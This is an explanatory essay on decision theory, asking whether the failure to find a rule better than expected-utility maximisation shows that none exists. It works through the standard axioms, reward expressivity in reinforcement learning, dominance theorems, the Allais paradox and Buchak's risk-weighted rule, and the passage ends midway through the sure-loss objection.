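# Does the failure to find a better decision rule than maximisation show that none exists?

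## The claim and the terms it uses

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a machine, ought to choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The orthodox answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing that option is called maximisation. Philosophers and economists have proposed many other rules, but none has won general acceptance. One might conclude from this that no better rule exists. Whether that follows depends on what several ordinary-looking words mean, and on reasoning about probability that is easy to get wrong.

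### A decision problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the theory with the example of someone planning a long walk and deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The walker has two options. The weather, which the walker cannot control, has two possible states, rain and no rain. Each combination of an option and a state determines an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is.

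| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

The last column is the sum of each utility multiplied by the probability of its state. Taking the umbrella gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. A maximiser therefore takes the umbrella, and would keep taking it until the chance of rain fell below one half.

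The utilities have to carry more information than a ranking. Suppose a second walker values the three outcomes at 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10. Dry and free is still best and wet is still worst, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice reverses. The two walkers rank the outcomes the same way but differ in how far apart they place them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave the theory its modern form in 1944, measured such distances with lotteries. They considered a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, and looked for the chance of the best at which a person would be indifferent between the gamble and having the middle outcome for certain. That chance is one half for the first walker and one third for the second. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change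 these chances or what a maximiser does.

### Rules, policies and rewards

A decision rule is a general procedure, such as maximisation, that takes the description of a choice and returns an option. Another rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the walker who follows it takes the umbrella. A third considers only the best outcomes, so the walker who follows it leaves the umbrella at home. Each of these last two rules returns the same option for both walkers, because it uses only the ranking of the outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues for maximisation over such rules on the simple ground that an adequate rule should consider every outcome an act might have and weigh each in proportion to its probability. The first requirement is hard to deny. The second comes close to restating maximisation, and someone who doubts maximisation is likely to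 doubt this requirement.

A person can follow a rule, in this sense, without doing the calculation. *Decision Theory*, an article in a general encyclopedia, presents maximisation as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, on which rational choosers act as if they maximised, however they actually reason. A quick habit that saves the walker ten minutes of arithmetic may be an excellent way to decide without being a rival to maximisation, since the reason for adopting it may be that it does well in expected utility once those ten minutes are counted.

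A policy, unlike a decision rule, specifies completely what an agent does in every situation it can meet in one environment. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, write it as a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next actions. "Take the umbrella whenever the forecast puts the chance of rain above one half" is a policy, or part of one. Maximisation produces this policy from the first walker's utilities and would produce a different one from the second's.

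Finding a better policy, which people do all the time, is different from finding a better decision rule. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards, consists largely of methods for finding better policies. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest expected sum of rewards, so maximisation is the standard for comparing policies. A chess program that plays better this morning than it did last night has a better policy by that standard, but its improvement is not evidence for or against the existence of a better decision rule.

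The quantity such programs maximise is usually a discounted sum. If the rewards received at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Now treat each whole course of events as an outcome and let G be its utility. Maximising expected reward then simply is maximising expected utility, and Murphy calls it an instance of the general principle.

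The converse does not hold, because some utility functions cannot be reproduced by any reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, an agent might need both a key and a map, in either order, and have no use for one without the other. Its utility function assigns 1 to a course of events that contains both and 0 to any other. No such reward can reproduce this function, assuming that the agent's observations do not record what it already holds. A future in which the agent finds only the map is worth 0, and so is a future in which it finds nothing. If the agent finds the key first, the first future becomes worth 1 while the second stays at 0. The reward for finding the key would therefore have to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but it must be the same in both.

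Bowling and colleagues identified the exact condition that rules out such cases. In this literature, an axiom is a requirement on preferences. If an agent's preferences meet four standard axioms, they fit some expected utility. To also fit a sum of step-by-step rewards, they must meet a fifth, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that adding the same step to the start of two courses of events multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. In the key-and-map case, the difference goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. If the reward may depend on the agent's entire history, the four standard axioms suffice, though the agent may then need a complete memory to compute the reward.

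A goal that reward maximisation cannot handle may pose no problem for expected utility theory, so refuting one does not automatically refute the other. Some criticisms do apply to both. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward number cannot express goals whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. Expected utility theory has the same difficulty, because one of its four axioms, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them.

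### The inference from a failed search

The argument from the record to the conclusion has four steps.

1. Able people have searched for a decision rule better than maximisation.
2. They have found none.
3. If such a rule existed, they would probably have found it.
4. So probably no such rule exists.

The first step is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a companion part on the rivals of expected utility. It describes them as theories that "attempt to do better" and traces them to four problems: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. The second step is less secure. No rival has won general acceptance, but a better rule could already be in print without having persuaded most of its readers. Lara Buchak, a philosopher whose theory treats risk aversion as a separate factor,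 would presumably disagree that the search has failed. The claim that nobody has found a better rule therefore depends on a judgement about the rivals.

Three claims are easily confused: that nobody has found a better rule than maximisation, that none exists, and that someone has proved that none exists. The third implies the second, and the second implies the first, but the reverse implications do not hold. Examining the candidates settles the first claim, and producing the proof and checking its assumptions settles the third. The second is harder to settle because it can be true even if nobody can prove it, and without a proof the only support for it is indirect.

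As a deduction, the inference fails, because there could be a better rule that nobody has thought of. We can make it valid by strengthening the third step to say that if a better rule existed, someone would *certainly* have found it. The argument then has the form known as modus tollens (if X then Y; not Y; therefore not X). But nobody has grounds for the stronger premise, because no search of this kind has been thorough enough to make a miss impossible.

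Sober (2002) shows in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that modus tollens has no valid probabilistic counterpart. If a hypothesis makes an observation improbable and the observation occurs, it does not follow that the hypothesis is probably false. For example, if you draw a card at random from a normal deck, you will probably not get the seven of hearts, because the chance is 1 in 52. If you do get it, you cannot conclude from this alone that the deck was probably abnormal or the draw rigged. An observation that is improbable on a hypothesis can leave the hypothesis as believable as before if the alternatives were unlikely to begin with or made the observation no more probable.

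The same gap lies between the third and fourth steps. Suppose the search had an 80 per cent chance of finding a better rule if one existed, and no chance of seeming to find one if none did. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a better rule existed should lower that to about 17 per cent after the search fails. Someone who started at 95 per cent should lower it only to about 79 per cent. They would then disagree about whether a better rule probably exists, though both had reasoned correctly from the same search.

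Still, the failure is some evidence that no better rule exists. On Sober's account, an observation favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. A search is certain to find nothing if no better rule exists, but less than certain to find nothing if one does exist and the search had some chance of finding it. The probabilistic form of the inference may therefore be sound, but how strongly the failure supports the conclusion depends on probabilities that the four steps do not include.

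Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, examine similar reasoning by scientists who trust a theory because, despite long effort, nobody has found another that meets the same constraints. They prove that, under some mild assumptions, this failure should raise one's confidence in the theory. The two most important assumptions are that the failure would not change the confidence of someone who already knew how many alternatives exist, and that this number is independent of how hard the problem is. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as one is not certain that there are. But the failure also raises the probability that the problem is too hard for present methods, and may raise it by more than it raises confidence in the theory.

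Only part of this carries over to decision rules. The theorem is about whether a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and a decision rule makes no predictions for observations to confirm. The intermediate step, from a failed search to a smaller expected number of alternatives, does carry over, but loosely, because Dawid and colleagues need only that the alternatives are probably few, while the inference about maximisation needs there to be no better rules. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument* objects that their proof begs the question against anyone who does not already accept that theories can gain support without empirical data. That objection concerns theories of the physical world, and a claim about which decision rules exist does not seem to depend on it.

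The opposing argument is that there are a vast number of possible decision rules and people have examined only a few, so some rule is probably better than maximisation.

The two arguments cannot be weighed against each other until four terms are clear. The first is the standard of "better". Utilities measured with lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, already assume that the walker weighs chances as a maximiser does, so a rival rule scored on that scale starts at a disadvantage. The second is the class of candidates. A rule that needs unlimited computing time, or that handles only one kind of choice, may or may not qualify, and the number of possible rules means little until we know which ones do. The third is the quality of the search, which depends on where people looked and whether they would have recognised a better rule, as well as on how long they looked. The fourth is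 the starting probability, which is how likely a better rule was before anyone began to look, and it is the hardest of the four to settle.

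## What it would mean for a rule to be better than maximisation

A rule could be better than maximisation in at least five ways. It might score higher on the quantity that the maximiser pursues. It might do at least as well whatever the world is like, and sometimes better. It might satisfy more of the requirements on rational preferences, get better results for an agent that knows little and calculates slowly, or agree more closely with people's considered judgments about particular cases. The claim that no better rule exists is true by definition on some of these standards and an open question on others. Where it is true by definition, a failed search cannot add support to it.

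### A higher score on the maximiser's own objective

The usual model for an agent that knows exactly how its environment works is a Markov decision process, which RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* defines by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy.

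Consider a delivery van that is either sound or worn. Each day its owner can drive it or repair it. Driving earns 10 if the van is sound and 2 if it is worn, and leaves it worn either way. Repairing earns nothing and leaves the van sound the next day. With γ at 0.9, the four policies that depend only on the state of the van have these values:

| When sound | When worn | Value from sound | Value from worn |
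|---|---|---|---|
| drive | drive | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| drive | repair | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| repair | drive | 0 | 20.0 |
| repair | repair | 0 | 0 |

Driving the sound van and repairing the worn one is best from both starting points. Jamieson gives the general theorem in a university course on statistical reinforcement learning. In any finite, discounted process, some policy that uses only the current state and no randomness does at least as well from every state as every other policy, including those that remember the whole past and those that choose at random.

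The reason is a procedure called policy improvement. Suppose the owner always drives. A worn van then earns 2 a day for ever, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and a sound one is worth 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28. Repairing the worn van once, and then going back to always driving, is worth 0.9 × 28 = 25.2, which is more than 20. Repairing whenever the van is worn is worth at least as much as repairing once, because each further repair improves on driving the worn van from then on. The owner therefore switches to the policy in the table's second row. From there no single change helps, since repairing the sound van would be worth 47.4 instead of 52.6, and driving the worn one 44.6 instead of 47.4.

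In general, each round of improvement produces a policy that is no worse from any state and better from at least one. A finite process has finitely many policies of this kind, so the rounds must end, and when they do, no one-step departure improves on the policy. Nor does any departure of n steps, because its last step can be removed without loss, then the step before, and so on back to the beginning. An endless departure cannot do better either, because whatever happens after n steps is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so a long enough finite departure would nearly match any gain.

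By definition, no rule can achieve a higher expected reward than one that selects the policy with the highest expected reward. The theorem shows that such a policy exists in a finite, known environment. In other settings there may be no such policy. If an agent can name any positive whole number n and receives 1 − 1/n, it has no best option, so maximisation does not select one. But in a finite, known environment, a search for a rule that beats maximisation at its own objective is bound to fail, so its failure is not evidence of anything.

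One might reply that actual results matter, not expected ones. On a dry day, the walker who left the umbrella at home did better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an old argument that over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average result is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected one. On a thousand similar walks, taking the umbrella would almost certainly do better overall. The argument is weaker for choices such as a career or a marriage, which people make a few times at most. It also assumes that the repetitions do not influence one another, and it shows only that success is very likely.

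### Dominance

An agent may not know which of several worlds it lives in, and people may disagree about how probable each world is. One can still compare policies world by world. A policy dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high in every world and higher in at least one, and a policy is admissible if nothing dominates it. (Statisticians call these policies "decision rules", but each is a plan for a single problem.)

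*On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who values apples at 1 each and carrots at nothing. The farm may be normal, or it may be weird, so that planting apples yields carrots and planting carrots yields apples, though fewer of them. An empty field looks the same on both farms.

| | Normal farm | Weird farm |
|---|---|---|
| Plant apples | 10 | 0 |
| Plant carrots | 0 | 5 |
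| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The farmer can also randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between apples and carrots has an expected utility of 5 on the normal farm and 2.5 on the weird one. Planting either crop dominates doing nothing. Every mixture of apples and carrots is admissible, because raising expected utility on one farm always lowers it on the other.

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem for such problems. Suppose there are finitely many worlds, observations and actions, and the agent may randomise. Then a policy is admissible if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior (a probability distribution over the worlds) that gives every world a positive probability. In infinite problems the theorem needs further conditions, and some admissible policies are only limits of policies that maximise expected utility for a prior.

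One half of the proof shows that no policy can dominate a maximising one. A dominating policy would do better in some world with positive probability and worse in none, so its expected utility would be higher than the maximum, which is impossible. For the other half, Carlsmith plots each policy as a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different worlds. Because the agent can mix any two policies, the points form a region without dents or holes. Any improvement on an admissible policy would lie above it and to its right, where the region has no points, so a straight line (or its counterpart in more dimensions) separates the region from the possible improvements. The slope of that line gives a weight for each world, and the weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior. In the farm example, the weights are 1/3 for the normal farm and 2/3 for the weird one, which give every mixture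 of apples and carrots an expected utility of 10/3.

The theorem gives maximisation less of an advantage than it may seem to. A farmer who wants to make the worst case as good as possible will plant apples with probability 1/3 and carrots with probability 2/3, for an expected utility of 10/3 on either farm. This policy is admissible, so no maximising policy dominates it. If the weird farm would instead yield 10 apples rather than 5, the cautious farmer switches to a fair coin. A maximiser who thought the two farms equally likely might do the same. If we treat the cautious farmer as a maximiser, they have raised their probability for the normal farm from 1/3 to 1/2 after learning only that the weird farm is more productive. That looks odd, but it doesn't conflict with the theorem, which covers one problem at a time.

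Another limit is that the theorem assumes expected utility is the right measure of a gamble within each world. Suppose that, across two worlds, one option yields 10 and 0, a second yields 0 and 10, and a third yields 4 and 4. No prior makes the third option best, since both worlds would need a probability of at most 0.4. The theorem therefore implies that some option dominates it, and a coin toss between the other two does, because its expected utility is 5 in each world. Someone who prefers a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or nothing will not accept that the coin toss is better. Carlsmith lists such built-in assumptions among the theorem's weaknesses.

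Maximisation can even permit a dominated choice when some states have probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bet, due to Brian Skyrms, on a dart with an infinitely fine point. You lose $100 if the dart hits the exact centre of the board, and otherwise no money changes hands. The probability of hitting the centre is zero, so accepting and refusing the bet have the same expected utility, though refusing dominates. Kenny Easwaran proposes using dominance to break such ties. Maximisation with this tie-breaker is technically better than maximisation that settles ties at random, but it is still a version of maximisation rather than a rival to it.

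Newcomb's problem raises a deeper difficulty, because the choice is evidence about the state of the world. In the encyclopedia's version, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, so taking only the closed box is a dominated option. But if each outcome is weighted by its probability *given your choice*, as in Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $900,000 and taking both has $101,000. Causal decision theory uses probabilities that the choice does not affect, and it recommends taking both. The two versions of maximisation therefore disagree about whether to choose a dominated option.

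It has been proved that, under Wald's conditions, no policy dominates one that maximises expected utility while giving every world a positive probability. Outside those conditions, a limit of maximising policies can be dominated, as Charles Stein's work on estimating several averages at once showed. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied another case outside them, in which every computable environment is possible, and found that no policy dominates any other.

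### Meeting more axioms

A different way to judge a rule is by the preferences it produces. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", and pA + (1 − p)C for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, as Bowling and colleagues state them, are:

- **Completeness.** For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
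- **Independence.** For any C and any p between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- **Continuity.** If A ≽ B ≽ C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. Someone then offers you a choice between two coins with the same chance of landing heads. The first gives you an apple on heads, the second gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. Independence requires you to prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

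According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The proof is easiest to see when there is a best outcome and a worst one. Continuity implies that each outcome is as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best in that gamble. Independence lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without changing how good the lottery is. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and the worst, and the chance of the best is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, which is the lottery's expected utility. Since a larger chance of the best is better, the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.

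Any rule whose preferences do not fit some expected utility must therefore break at least one of the four axioms. For example, the rule that ranks options only by their worst outcomes puts being dry but encumbered above being wet. Suppose the walker faces a choice between two gambles on a coin toss. Tails leaves the walker wet in both, while heads leaves the walker dry but encumbered in one and wet in the other. Both gambles have the same worst outcome, so the rule is indifferent between them, which breaks independence.

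A goal familiar to engineers also violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one expected reward while keeping a second within a limit. Suppose a taxi company wants as much profit as possible with an expected risk of at most 1. Plan A has a profit of 4 and no risk, and plan B has a profit of 10 and a risk of 2, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the company follows its plan or keeps its taxis in the garage, which brings neither profit nor risk. The company now prefers plan B, because its expected risk falls to 1, which is within the limit, and its expected profit is 5, compared with 2 for plan A.

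If a better rule is one that satisfies more of these four axioms, then no rule is better than maximisation, because maximisation satisfies them all. But rationality may not require all four. Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness, and Melvin Hausner developed one without continuity, in which an option has several utilities instead of one. Someone who thinks that rationality does not require completeness will not fault a rule for leaving some pairs of options unranked.

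A well-known objection is that, even if we accept the axioms, they don't show that the agent is really maximising anything. The theorem establishes that we can describe the agent's preferences as maximising expected utility, but other descriptions fit the same preferences. The first walker's choices fit probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. They fit equally well with "degrees of belief" of 0.36 and 0.16, which don't add up to 1, if the walker weighs each utility by the square root of the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the general point to Jean Hampton, Lyle Zynda, and Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg.

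The encyclopedia gives three replies. The first is to stipulate that having certain beliefs and utilities just is having the corresponding preferences, but one must then explain why the expected-utility description is more useful than the others. The second is to offer probabilities and utilities as tidier substitutes for ordinary belief and desire, though Meacham and Weisberg think they are poor substitutes. The third, Zynda's, is that facts about belief exist apart from preferences and settle which description is correct, but one must then say what those facts are. A simpler answer may be enough for comparing rules. If two rules lead to the same preferences in every case, neither gives better advice, whatever happens in the agent's head. If a rule leads to preferences that no expected utility fits, it breaks an axiom.

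The objection does count against the stronger claim that we ought to maximise the expected amount of some good we can measure independently. A doctor who would rather save five lives for certain than take an even chance of saving eleven or none can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that rises less steeply as the number of lives grows. The theorem does not imply that this doctor should maximise the expected number of lives saved.

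### What reward maximisation leaves out

A reward that depends only on the latest step, known as a Markov reward, cannot express every goal, as the key-and-map case showed. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a designer can always find a reward that makes a chosen set of policies optimal and every other policy worse. Their simplest counterexample has two states and two actions, a and b. The designer accepts "a then b" and "b then a", but not "a then a" or "b then b".

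The proof takes a few lines in the case where the agent passes from the first state to the second whatever it does, and then stops. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards in the two states. The four policies have these values:

- a then b: r₁(a) + γr₂(b)
- b then a: r₁(b) + γr₂(a)
- a then a: r₁(a) + γr₂(a)
- b then b: r₁(b) + γr₂(b)

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because each total contains all four rewards once. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, their total would be larger. So no choice of rewards produces the ranking the designer wants.

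Abel and colleagues prove that the example holds for every discount factor and every way of moving between the two states. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives the general reason. A Markov reward fixes a set of optimal actions for each state separately, and any policy that chooses from those sets is optimal. If a and b are each optimal in both states, every combination of them is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express the task "always go in the same direction" on a grid, or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

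These failures also occur in randomly generated cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It is much easier to find a reward for a single policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the desired policy is deterministic and needs no memory, the designer can give +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other.

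Expected utility can represent this task, since the utility function can assign 1 to "a then b" and "b then a" and 0 to the other two sequences. But the task violates the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, because whether a or b is the better second action depends on which came first.

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues settled when the hypothesis holds. They did not show that it holds for every goal, although *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls it "axiomatically settled" by their work. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports that a designer who uses several rewards instead of one can pick out any set of deterministic policies, though Bowling and colleagues note that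 this gain requires breaking at least one axiom.

If "better" means able to serve more goals, maximising expected utility over whole courses of events is already a better rule than maximising Markov reward. An argument from failed searches that treats these two kinds of maximisation as the same starts from a false premise.

### Limited knowledge and computing power

The owner in the van example knew every reward and consequence. Jamieson contrasts board games, where a program can compute the exact next position, with problems such as choosing drugs for a particular patient, where the agent must learn what its actions do by trying them. In problems of the second kind, a maximiser relies on a prior, and a bad prior can do lasting harm.

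Suppose one slot machine pays 0.5 on every play. Another pays either 1 every time or nothing ever, and one play reveals which. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying with the familiar machine is worth 5. Trying the other is worth 10 if it pays, and 4.5 if it does not and the player goes back. A maximiser tries it only if the probability that it pays is above 1 in 11. A maximiser who puts that probability at 5 per cent will never play it, and so will never discover that it pays, if it does. An optimist, who acts on the most favourable hypothesis that experience has not yet refuted, will try it. Compared with staying, the optimist loses 0.5 if the machine pays nothing and gains 5 if it pays.

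Bowling and colleagues report that Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who studied optimistic agents in general, concluded that maximising expected utility can by itself be strictly worse than optimism. The slot machines suggest that this depends on how we judge the agents. The optimist does better in one world and has a smaller worst-case shortfall (0.5 against 5), but its expected value is lower by the maximiser's own prior (4.775 against 5). If we judge instead by how often each kind of world really occurs, we introduce new probabilities, and a maximiser who used those would do at least as well as the optimist. The claim that no better rule exists is therefore false for a maximiser with a fixed and badly chosen prior, and true by definition for one whose prior matches the probabilities we judge by. It is still an open question what an agent should do when nobody knows which prior is right.

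Limits on computing power lead to a similar division. A program that tries to work out the exact expected utility of every chess move will run out of time, and one that uses rough estimates will beat it. Maximisation is therefore easy to improve on as a procedure to carry out literally. As with the walker's quick habit, a defender of maximisation can judge the procedures themselves by expected utility and choose, from all the programs that would run on a given computer, the one with the most. No other program in that set can have more expected utility, by definition, but in general nobody knows how to find the best one. Some general and usable procedure might still do better than the approximations to maximisation now in use, and people can test candidates by running them.

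### Agreement with judgements about cases

The remaining standard is the one that philosophers who reject maximisation most often appeal to. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
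| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A removes the risk of winning nothing, and prefer D to C, because a 10 per cent chance of winning is hardly less than an 11 per cent chance and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences, because A has a higher expected utility than B only if 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0), and C has a higher expected utility than D under the same condition. The lotteries in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11, where A matches C and B matches D.

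Warren Quinn's self-torturer example challenges transitivity instead. The self-torturer wears a device with settings from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is agony, and he can never turn it down. Each step up pays him $10,000 and makes no difference he can feel. It seems reasonable for him to prefer every setting to the one before it, but also to prefer 0 to 1,000. No assignment of utilities can represent these preferences, because utility would have to rise at every step and still end lower than it began.

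The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three responses to the Allais paradox. Leonard Savage and Howard Raiffa held that the preferences are irrational, so a rule is no better for allowing them. Lara Buchak holds that they are permissible, and her rule allows them by including a separate factor for risk aversion. Others describe the outcomes in more detail, to include the disappointment of getting nothing after turning down a certain $100 million. Getting nothing in lottery D doesn't involve that disappointment, so the two outcomes may have different utilities.

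This last response saves maximisation, but it could save it from any counterexample. John Broome pointed out that if we may redescribe outcomes freely, we can make any preferences fit expected utility. The claim that no rule fits our judgements better would then be true by definition, and maximisation would no longer rule anything out. Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. Maximisation then rules out some preferences again, but applying it requires judging which differences justify a preference.

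With outcomes held fixed in this way, some rules fit some judgements better than maximisation does. It is still open whether any rule fits our judgements better as a whole, because a rule that fits the common choices in the Allais paradox may recommend choices elsewhere that people find worse. The disagreement over axioms also depends on our judgements, since every rival breaks one of the four axioms and people decide whether that is acceptable largely by thinking about cases.

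A failed search can therefore be informative only where the answer is not already fixed, namely in the comparison of judgements and in the open parts of the problem of limited agents. Someone who gives a better rule no chance of existing, because a definition or proof excludes it, will still give it no chance after a century of failure. Even under the open standards, some failures are easier to interpret than others. If a practical procedure does worse than its competitors on a fair set of tests, everyone can see that it failed. But a rival theory may fail to win acceptance either because it fits our judgements badly or because its readers started with different judgements.

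## The rival rules proposed so far and what each one costs

The argument from a failed search assumes that the search has failed, which depends on what the rivals to maximisation achieve and what is wrong with them. Some rivals give up an axiom to fit judgements that maximisation cannot. Others, their supporters say, leave people better off by the maximiser's own measure.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

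In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing the second $50 less than the first, which is true only of Alice.

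Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), adds a third ingredient to probabilities and utilities. This is a risk function r, which describes how much weight a person gives to a chance of improvement. List an option's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pₖ be the probability of getting xₖ or something better. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(p₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

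The calculation starts with the worst outcome, because the person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain adds only a quarter of that gain, so Bob values the coin toss at $25. If r is 0 for every probability below 1, only the worst outcome counts.

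Buchak presents the Allais choices with prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Suppose that nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses the name Rhoda for an agent with r(p) = p². Rhoda and a maximiser with the same utilities would value the four lotteries as follows:

| Lottery | $5m | $1m | Nothing | Expected utility | Rhoda's value |
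|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot at $5m | 10% | – | 90% | 0.20 | 0.0200 |
| Long shot at $1m | – | 11% | 89% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| Mixed gamble | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| Sure million | – | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.0000 |

In the mixed gamble, Rhoda has a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, so its value is 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. She takes the long shot at $5 million in one choice and the sure million in the other. Most people choose this way, but no assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. The maximiser takes the long shot and the mixed gamble.

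With r(p) = p², the pattern appears whenever the utility of $5 million lies between 1.21 and 2.99, so it does not depend on choosing one particular utility. Raising the chance of a prize from 99 to 100 per cent adds 0.0199 to its weight in Rhoda's calculation, while raising it from 10 to 11 per cent adds 0.0021. A maximiser would give the two increases equal weight.

The rule also avoids an implausible consequence that the economist Matthew Rabin found in the usual account of caution. Suppose a maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If their caution comes only from a utility function that flattens out as wealth grows, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Bob, who values each dollar equally, also refuses the small bet, because he values it at −100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50. But he accepts the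 larger bet if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

Buchak gives up the independence axiom and its counterpart for choices without given probabilities, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, if two options have the same result in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. She keeps a restricted version, which applies only among options whose results put the events in the same order from worst to best.

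Even the rule's success with Allais is disputed. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that the usual examples treat the prizes as final, although the theory is meant for outcomes that include everything the person cares about. They find that Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking under one natural description of the Allais gambles in these terms.

### The charge of a sure loss

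The best-known objection to giving up independence concerns a series of choices. Suppose Rhoda holds the mixed gamble as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. Tickets 1 to 10 pay $5 million, ticket 11 pays nothing and the rest pay $1 million. A dealer offers to exchange the gamble for the sure million, for a fee that would lower her utility by 0.005. She accepts, because she values the million less the fee at 0.995 and the gamble at only 0.9901.

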